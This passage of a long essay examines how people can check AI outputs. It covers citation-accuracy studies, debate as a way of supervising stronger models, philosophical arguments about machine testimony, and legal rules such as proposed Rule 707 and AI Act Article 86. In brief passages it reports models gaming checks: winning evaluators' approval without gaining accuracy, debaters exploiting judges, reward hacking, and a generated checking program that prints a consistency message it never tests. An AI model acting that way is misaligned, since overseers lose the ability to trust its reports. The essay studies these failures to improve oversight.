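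The first question still catches many errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found that only 49.34% were fully correct. A correct reference can still fail to support the claim, so the study calls this figure an upper bound on how reliable the citations are. But the study counted a typing error the same as more serious mistakes, and a reader can often find the right paper despite a typo, so the figure isn't quite an upper bound.

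*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines the second question using 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses weren't fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, but just over half of the responses had no unsupported statements. If unsupported statements occurred independently at that rate, only 17% of responses with five statements would have none. They therefore seem to cluster in certain responses, so a reader who finds one should be more suspicious of the rest of that response.

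Newer models have the same problem with longer reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. So a reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant title has learned very little about whether the claim is accurate.

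When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are now several releases old, so current models may do better.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The counting rules probably explain part of the difference. Onweller and colleagues' test fails a claim if the source doesn't address it or is unclear about it. It also applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, even though the citation may not be meant for all of them.

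An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false or even invented. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research systems in which some agents search and take notes and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of those were statements that its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a needed source.

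Many of the errors seem to arise when a system combines sources. In a second system, MS-Agent, summaries of single documents had errors in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. AI-Q's summaries, which covered all the documents returned by a search, had errors in 62%. The systems use different models, which could explain some of the gap, but the result fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that more searching led to less accurate citations.

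Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so all these studies except the orthopaedic one used a model to check them. Hirsch and colleagues compared their model with human judgements on 50 sentences, and it chose the same label for 76% of them. That is good enough to compare two systems, but a doctor who needs to know whether a particular dose is right should read the source.

Even a perfect check of each claim against its source would miss some errors. If the source is wrong, a claim can match it exactly and still be false. An output can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose that of eight good trials of a drug, five found a benefit and three found none. If a summary describes and cites only the five, and does so accurately, every claim in it will pass.

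### Argument from both sides

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise machines more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If one model's answer left out three relevant trials, for example, its opponent would have a good reason to mention them.

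Carro, Mester and colleagues review the early debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022, short debates about long reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. But in a 2023 study that let the debaters read a text the judge couldn't see, judges did better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models acting as judges in the same hidden-text setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Kenton and colleagues tried debates without a hidden text that year, judges didn't consistently do better than when they answered alone.

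A simpler format has one model present both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a study with 80 crowdworkers, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that this format made people rely less on wrong explanations, much as Palod and colleagues' results suggested. It was not significantly better than giving people a search engine.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, people had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started, by design, with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one answer in three turns of up to 100 words.

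Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, or from 38 to 53 people out of 92. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. That group started well below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The final 9-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so most of these judges were still far from reliable.

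Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, the more confident were more often right. In the pooled results, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. Combining independent votes, giving more weight to confident judges, raised group accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

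Model judges did much worse. When they had no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance. One plausible explanation is that a judge who is already usually right has little to gain from hearing a capable model argue for the wrong answer.

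Some results also cast doubt on whether truth has an advantage. Carro and colleagues put seven copies of one model on a panel and planted true beliefs in some and false ones in others. During discussion, 16.5% of outvoted judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer, while only 8.6% of outvoted judges with false beliefs adopted it. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, where 11.1% of the first group gave up the right answer and 27.8% of the second adopted it. This is a good reason not to treat several copies of one model as independent examiners.

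*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* helps explain debate's mixed record. In its experiments on code and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic joined. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so the later rounds may not be worth running.

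It is fair to compare debate in general with simpler methods. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)* cites a 2024 finding that, on reasoning problems, debate between models did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. The paper itself uses debate for training, with a weaker model as the judge. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

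### Four principles for evidence

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, argue that machines should deliver evidence with their answers. They want people to be able to verify the evidence without trusting the model, to check it more easily than the machine produced it, and to revise it when they find gaps. The form of the evidence should also suit the field and the user. By these principles, the three methods have different strengths:

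| Principle | Stability tests | Source checks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the model | Anyone can rerun them, but the evidence is still the model's answers | Yes, if the reader can open the sources | Only where the judge can check what the debaters claim |
| Easier to check than to produce | No, since one answer takes about 30 more queries | Usually for one claim, but a long report can take hours | Quick to read, but hard to judge well |
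| Open to revision | Add the exceptions that the tests found | Correct the claim, cite a better source or delete it | Answer the objection |
| Suited to the field | Choices between options | Research summaries and factual reports | Disputed questions with a capable critic |

Source checking is the most independent of these methods, and independence matters most when the model may be biased. Debate gains some of this independence if the judge can open the sources the debaters cite.

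A check can easily look independent without testing anything, as a legal example from Bowers and Ludäscher shows. The case was about whether a woman who tests hotel websites for disability access could sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. A language model extracted 40 arguments from the legal briefs, mapped which ones attacked or supported which, and wrote a program to check the map. The program confirms that every link joins two listed arguments. It also prints a message that the filing order of the briefs is consistent, but it never compares the order, so the message would appear even if the order were wrong. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it, and they accept that only experts can judge whether the law is right.

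In the proposed workflow, a model scores each answer with its evidence, and the system revises the answer until it scores high enough to show to the user. Like any check that allows repeated attempts, this gives wrong answers more chances to pass. It is also risky because supporting explanations make many model judges more lenient.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) gives an example of evidence suited to a field. It scores financial documents from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including whether each claim leads back to a source passage, whether the model skipped a required step, and whether a reviewer can verify the result. Checking for skipped steps could catch some omissions that claim-by-claim checking misses. Ahuja wants an expert to be able to verify the whole document in minutes, a sensible requirement for busy reviewers. But the published scores came from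 four model judges, so bankers might not agree with them.

An employer could combine the methods to check one hiring recommendation by swapping the university names, comparing each claim about the candidates with their CVs, and asking another model to argue for the rejected candidate. If a candidate had invented a degree, the recommendation could still pass all three checks, and the employer would have to contact the university to find out.

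## Who must answer for a machine's claim

Suppose the employer hires the candidate with the invented degree. If a colleague had recommended this person, the employer could demand an explanation and take the colleague's next recommendation less seriously. A model can write an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Some philosophers think a claim justifies belief only if someone has to answer for it. If they are right, a machine's output does not justify belief until a person takes responsibility for it.

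### The space of reasons

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we call something knowledge, we place a claim in the "logical space of reasons" rather than describe what is going on in a person's head. In that space, other claims support it or conflict with it, and the person who makes it must be able to justify it.

In Robert Brandom's theory of assertion, understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Asserting something therefore commits the speaker to its consequences and to defending it with reasons. Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to and what they are entitled to say, which Brandom calls "deontic scorekeeping".

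A doctor who tells a patient "your chance of being ill is about 1.9%" is committed to denying that it is 99%. The doctor is also committed to acting consistently with the claim, so it would make no sense to then book an operation because of the test alone. Brandom contrasts such speakers with a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, so Brandom doubts that the child means it.

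Leite also ties justification to being able to defend a belief. Brandom goes further by making the duty to defend a claim part of what it is to assert anything.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's theory to argue that machines can't tell anyone anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. Asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
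2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So their outputs give nobody a reason for belief or action unless a person accepts responsibility for them.

The term "testimony gap" echoes "responsibility gap", the problem that arises when a machine causes harm and the people around it had too little control to deserve the blame. A testimony gap arises when nobody can verify a machine's output, so it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. Sparrow and Flenady think the two gaps often coincide. If a military system only lists targets but soldiers routinely attack them, that is no better than letting the system decide whom to kill.

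Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible. Sparrow and Flenady take their reason from Wittgenstein. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if we can make sense of their feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. Nobody knows what it would mean for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this is controversial, but their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

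The inference from "not testimony" to "no reason for belief" is weaker, because testimony is only one kind of evidence. Footprints aren't testimony either, but they are a good reason to believe someone walked past.

### Thermometers and parrots

A thermometer has no responsibilities, yet a reading of 39°C is a good reason to think a child has a fever. Sparrow and Flenady reply that in almost every such case a person has already vouched for the machine. A manufacturer or regulator vouched for the thermometer before anyone bought it, so its owner is really relying on them.

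Someone usually vouches for a machine's reading, but the reading can be good evidence even if no one does. Suppose a hiker finds an unmarked thermometer in an abandoned hut. It reads 0°C in melting snow and 37°C under the hiker's tongue, so when it reads 15°C the next day, the hiker has a good reason to believe it. Sparrow and Flenady can say that the hiker takes responsibility for this belief, since they allow people to draw their own conclusions from watching a machine. But the hiker is just as responsible for a belief about rain based on the clouds. If this counts as vouching, all evidence needs someone to vouch for it, and machines are not a special case.

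Sparrow and Flenady's other reply uses Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as you can infer something about the light when a photocell switches on. But when a person says the same words, you can also use the claim as a premise and hold the person to its consequences, such as that the thing isn't green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks and have no conceptual content.

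This reply concedes that a squawk can be evidence, so Sparrow and Flenady exaggerate when they call outputs that nobody vouches for "evidentially worthless". A two-year-old's claim can be evidence too. A sensible parent whose child says the house is on fire will look for smoke, even though the child can't take the blame for a false alarm. The argument supports only the familiar point that a machine's word isn't enough without some evidence that the machine is reliable.

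The parrot is also a poor comparison for a language model. It has one squawk, so you can test it by counting how often something red is there when it squawks. A model writes new sentences, and you have to understand each one to know what would make it wrong. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but say it can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so only the point about responsibility remains. Cappelen and Dever defend the view that AI outputs have content in their book, but Sparrow and Flenady leave its arguments for another occasion.

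### Accountability without remorse

Answering for a claim can mean giving reasons when someone asks, or taking the blame if the claim is wrong. Models can often give reasons. A model that has used a 5% false-alarm rate can point to the laboratory report that gave the figure, or withdraw the figure if there is no such report. Its users can keep score, much as Brandom describes, and stop asking it for drug doses after it gets several wrong.

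Sparrow and Flenady would presumably say that retraining a model doesn't hold it responsible. They link punishment to suffering and distinguish it from rehabilitation, which retraining most resembles. They may be right, but nobody has to feel remorse for an output to withstand examination.

Blame is still useful as an incentive. A surgeon who could lose a licence has a strong reason to check before speaking, and a patient who knows this has some evidence that the surgeon did check. Training also penalises models for bad answers, but only for those it identifies as bad. Wen and colleagues trained a model on evaluators' approval, and it became better at winning approval without becoming noticeably more accurate.

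### Whose speech is it?

Other philosophers want to keep the idea that machines can tell people things. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for cases in which a device fills the role of a speaker without being one in the full human sense. The term fits how people use chatbots, since they ask questions and believe the answers. But it doesn't settle when they should believe an answer, so they would still need to check it or know how accurate the machine has been.

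Philip Nickel suggests treating some machine speech as "proxy speech", for which law or convention makes somebody else responsible. A Canadian tribunal did something like this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

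Sparrow and Flenady warn that such arrangements can be unjust, because they may hold people to claims that they never made and had no way to verify. This is a serious objection to blaming an individual engineer for one of a model's millions of answers, but a weaker objection to making a company pay for mistakes in a service it chose to offer. Compensation doesn't justify the original belief, though, because what the chatbot wrote about the fare was false whether or not the airline was responsible for it.

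### What a voucher adds

Sparrow and Flenady let the wider community decide who may vouch for a machine. That person should be qualified and well placed to judge, which usually means having some way to tell whether the machine is working. Someone with a record of sound judgement may qualify without a full explanation of how the machine works, if they have watched it perform reliably over time. Sparrow and Flenady say that people can plaster over the testimony gap but never close it, because the community can later withdraw its acceptance, much as judges can overturn a precedent.

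They also think reliability isn't the only thing to assess. If police use a system's predictions to arrest members of a minority they have long over-policed, the people affected can object to that use no matter how well the system performs.

If a person vouching for a machine's claim is challenged and replies only that "the machine said so", Sparrow and Flenady count this as an excuse, not a justification. A justification would give reasons for thinking the machine reliable. So even in their own theory, the justification rests mostly on the machine's reliability, while the person vouching collects the evidence for it and answers questions.

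A signature by itself doesn't make an output more likely to be right. The drug-dose model gave the right dose 75 times out of 100. If a doctor signs all 100 answers without reading them, 75% of the signed answers are right. If the doctor checks each one, catches 20 of the 25 errors and passes every correct dose, 75 of the 80 signed answers are right, or 94%. The signatures look the same in both cases, so a patient needs to know what the doctor did before signing. The people who checked the Riemann proof could say what they had done, even though other mathematicians complained that nobody could be responsible for the whole document.

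### What the law asks for

Several legal rules already make someone answer for a machine's output, or would if they took effect. They differ in what that person or organisation has to provide:

| Rule | Who must answer | What they must provide | Main concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for invented citations, US courts | The lawyer who files the document | Citations that the lawyer has checked | A responsible person |
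| Proposed Rule 707, US federal courts | The party that offers the output as evidence | Proof that the method works and suits the case | Reliability |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU | The company that controls the data processing | An intelligible account of how it used someone's data | Faithful stated reasons |
| Article 86 of the AI Act, EU | The organisation that uses the system | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Stated reasons |

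### Invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance, which was not an independent check. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He also faulted them for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them.

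American federal courts already had a rule that works much like Brandom's account of assertion. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who present a document certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A language model's average accuracy is a weak defence for a lawyer who files its fake citations. Even if 99% of its citations were real, the lawyer could have found the others by quickly looking up each case.

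Courts were still relying on such general duties in 2026. In June, Judge Leonie Brinkema said that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, had no plans for standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Fairness is less of a problem here than in most cases of the testimony gap, because lawyers can check what they file and have agreed to answer for it.

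### Proposed Rule 707

Expert witnesses in US federal courts must satisfy Rule 702, which requires their methods to be reliable. A party might avoid that test by offering a machine's output without an expert. For example, the witness who presents a facial recognition match might have only "pressed the button" and not know how the system works.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to close this loophole. A party offering such an output would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The draft note sensibly addresses the generality problem by directing courts to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances and whether its training data represent the relevant population.

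According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the version published in August 2025 didn't apply to simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. A revised draft from May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence and exempts processes so well established that a court can accept their reliability without proof.

Some people who commented on the first version said an expert should always have to appear, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result. The court could still admit it if an expert described how the developers trained the system and showed that validation studies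 found a low error rate.

This makes reliability the standard and an expert's explanation the usual way to prove it. The other side can also question the expert. The committee worries that lawyers can't cross-examine a machine. So when no expert appears at trial, it suggests that judges consider telling juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a past chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section objects that the rule rests on a flawed premise, because AI outputs are not testimony and don't express human opinions. Sparrow and Flenady would agree about the outputs. But the draft rule applies to an output that would have to pass the expert test if a witness had said the same thing, and an unreliable match can mislead a jury whether or not we call it testimony.

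Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided to put off another round of public comment and consult technology experts in the autumn first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Rule 702 still applies when an expert relies on AI, but the committee thinks it is unclear whether Rule 702 covers AI output offered without an expert.

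### A refused phone contract

European law has focused more on what an organisation must tell the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found that she couldn't afford it.

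CK asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough. She couldn't tell from the equal weighting what value the company had assigned to her age or address, or what would have changed the result.

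A court in Vienna had to enforce the earlier decision, and it referred the case to the Court of Justice because it needed to know exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to CK. The Vienna court's expert had recommended disclosing the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended disclosing a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could verify the explanation.

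The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It may be appropriate to explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. If CK had learned, for instance, that the same application from another address would have succeeded, she would have known what to challenge.

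The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. But a short explanation that CK can understand may be hard for her to verify, and she may find the formula she would need to check it hard to understand. The Court partly addresses this by requiring a company that claims trade secrecy to show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

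The right applies to the credit assessor as well as to the company that refuses the contract. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs To Be Provided To Data Subjects* explains. The 2025 ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue. It doesn't require the score to be accurate, and a company could truthfully report a factor that was not a good reason to refuse anyone.

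### Article 86

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer might therefore try to avoid it by having a manager approve every recommendation from a hiring model, even if the manager never disagrees. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, as agentliability.eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The article applies to certain high-risk systems whose outputs lead to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Having to describe that role could make it harder for the manager to present routine approval as independent judgement.

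It is less clear whether the right already applies. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU brought into force amendments called the Digital Omnibus. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the Act's general start date stayed the same and only certain duties and types of system got more time. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. A candidate the manager rejected in November 2026 could argue that Article 86 was already in force, because it isn't in the chapter that sets the main duties for high-risk systems. The employer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk didn't yet apply.

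## How strict the standard should be

If the manager had rejected the candidate on a hunch, without using a hiring model, Article 86 would not apply. Some philosophers think rules like this hold machines to a stricter standard than people for no good reason, while others think machines need the extra scrutiny. A related question is how thoroughly to check an output, whether from a person or a machine, when a mistake would have serious consequences.

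### The case against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue as follows:

1. People's stated reasons often leave out what actually moved them, so human decisions aren't much more transparent than a machine's.
2. We usually accept those reasons as enough, without asking how the person's brain produced the decision.
3. Machines can give similar reasons, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the result.
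4. How much transparency we demand should depend on the stakes, not on who or what is deciding.
5. So we shouldn't insist on seeing a machine's inner workings when we would accept ordinary reasons from a person.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

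Zerilli and colleagues were responding to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. That rule could harm people. If a program wrongly refuses 2% of good loan applicants and human officers wrongly refuse 6%, keeping the officers until the program can fully explain its decisions means wrongly refusing an extra 4 in every 100 good applicants.

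The second premise is weaker, because people who give a reason often stick to it. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, participants kept choosing the face they had defended. Even an invented reason can therefore help predict what someone will do next. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations also help predict their behaviour, but researchers would have to measure whether they help as much as people's reasons do.

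### The case for a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in some settings. Their first argument is:

1. Decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as people can make them at a reasonable cost.
2. Sometimes the only way to explain a bad decision is to look at the design of whatever made it.
3. People can often inspect and change a program's design, but they can't do this with a brain.
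4. So, by default, we should demand more transparency from programs than from people.

Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would leave out the fact that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane.

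The second argument is about networks that have no ordinary reasons to give:

1. An ordinary reason has to mention something people can understand, such as "it has four legs".
2. Some networks recognise a dog from a combination of pixel values that matches no such description.
3. So an account of the design is the only explanation available for these networks, and we have to ask for more than we ask of people.

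The first argument is convincing where inspection is easy and informative, as it was for the Boeing software. The second is right that Zerilli and colleagues' third premise has a gap, but its remedy wouldn't help much. A reader may have the details of an opaque network's design and still learn very little from them, so test results would usually be more useful.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but thinks their hidden processes are more dangerous. Human minds work in broadly similar ways and change slowly, so we know roughly what to expect from them, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill says that if new kinds of humans appeared who were just as varied and unpredictable, we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either. On this view, asking more of machines is not a double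 standard, because the same test of stability, uniformity and safety applies to humans and machines.

### Differences that matter

Hill's argument helps explain why unfamiliar mistakes are a problem. A junior lawyer might misread a case but would rarely invent one, so a supervisor used to human mistakes might not check that every case exists. Hill probably exaggerates how uniform people are. A hospital can also learn a model's typical mistakes by testing it, but may have to test again when the developer updates the model.

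A model can also repeat one mistake across millions of uses. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country too, and that a bigger impact means higher stakes, which call for more transparency from people and machines alike. They are right about the size of the harm, but they overlook what happens when everyone makes the same mistake. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that institutions sharing one model lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives them the same answer, the chance is 20%.

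Machines produce polished text easily, and they can't lose a job or go to prison. Training rewards can act much like bad incentives, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. This weakens Zerilli and colleagues' earlier argument that the lack of penalties doesn't matter because nobody can give a machine an incentive to behave badly in the first place.

These differences are good reasons to check machines more often, but they don't require a separate standard. For both people and machines, we can ask how likely the output is to be wrong, whether an examiner would notice, and how much harm a mistake would do. If a machine has a better record than people at some task and its mistakes are just as easy to catch, it needs less checking under the same standard.

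### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Rejecting good outputs can also do harm. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to get explanations. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Lithium, like Babic and colleagues' example of paracetamol, helps patients although nobody is sure how it works. London added that plausible explanations have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this theory was false.

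London wanted hospitals to use each system only for the exact task it was tested on. One neural network shows why. It correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. A test of its predictions on past patients wouldn't have revealed the danger, but a doctor who saw how it treated asthma might have spotted it immediately. Explanations can therefore help people decide what to test.

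Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to interpret its outputs and may ignore them. They cite evidence that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and whether they follow a system's advice has nothing to do with whether it is right:

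| System | Right | Doctors follow it | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 95% | 60% of the time | 89% |
| Interpretable | 92% | 90% of the time | 91% |

The less accurate system leads to better decisions here. If doctors followed both systems equally often, the opaque one would do better.

There may not always be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that simpler models can perform about as well as deep networks when the data are well structured, as medical data often are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of an opaque system can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and machines. Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers, so a hospital would need to test whether they help its own doctors.

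The two sides disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London also wanted trials that measure what happens to patients, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits. If a good trial shows that patients do better with an opaque system, it would be hard to justify withholding it just because nobody can explain it. Blackman, who reviewed both sides' arguments, finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

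### Inductive risk

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

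One objection, associated with Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists only need to report probabilities and can let other people decide what to accept. A machine could do the same by telling a nurse that a dose is 98% likely to be right. Rudner's answer was that anyone who reports a probability of 98% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%. Isaac Levi objected that value judgements affect how we should act but not what we should believe. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Rudner's defenders haven't refuted either objection. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise on public decisions.

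Levi's distinction works well for machine outputs. High stakes justify more checking, but they aren't evidence for or against the output. The clinic screening 100,000 people has more reason than a single patient to check the 5% false-alarm rate. Both have the same evidence for that rate, so they should be equally confident in it.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, use the same idea to decide when a model should answer a question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses R points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, so the model should answer when

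p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L)

With R = 2, a model's confidence should be at least 50% if the penalty for a mistake is 5 points, and at least 97% if the penalty is 100.

A model that is better at solving problems isn't always better at deciding when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had answers, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But Sol refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and Sol's overall score was slightly lower. The scores favour cautious models because half the questions in this test called for a refusal, which is probably a far higher share than most users ask. Model judges also decided how much each mistake counted, and people checked only a selection of those decisions.

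### When a check pays

Suppose an output has probability p of being right, and an error would cost L dollars. Relying on it unchecked costs (1 − p) × L on average. A check that catches a share d of errors leaves an average loss of (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost of the check itself. The check pays if this total is lower than the loss without it, which simplifies to:

cost of check < (1 − p) × d × L

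Suppose an output is correct with probability p = 0.98, a check catches an error with probability d = 0.9, and each uncaught error costs L = $10,000. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong and would cost $200,000. Checking all 1,000 catches 18 of the errors and saves $180,000, or $180 per output. A $50 review is therefore worth paying for, but a $500 panel costs more than it saves.

A more accurate machine can need a more expensive check if its mistakes are costlier. These examples all use d = 0.9:

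| Output | Chance it is right | Loss from an error | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
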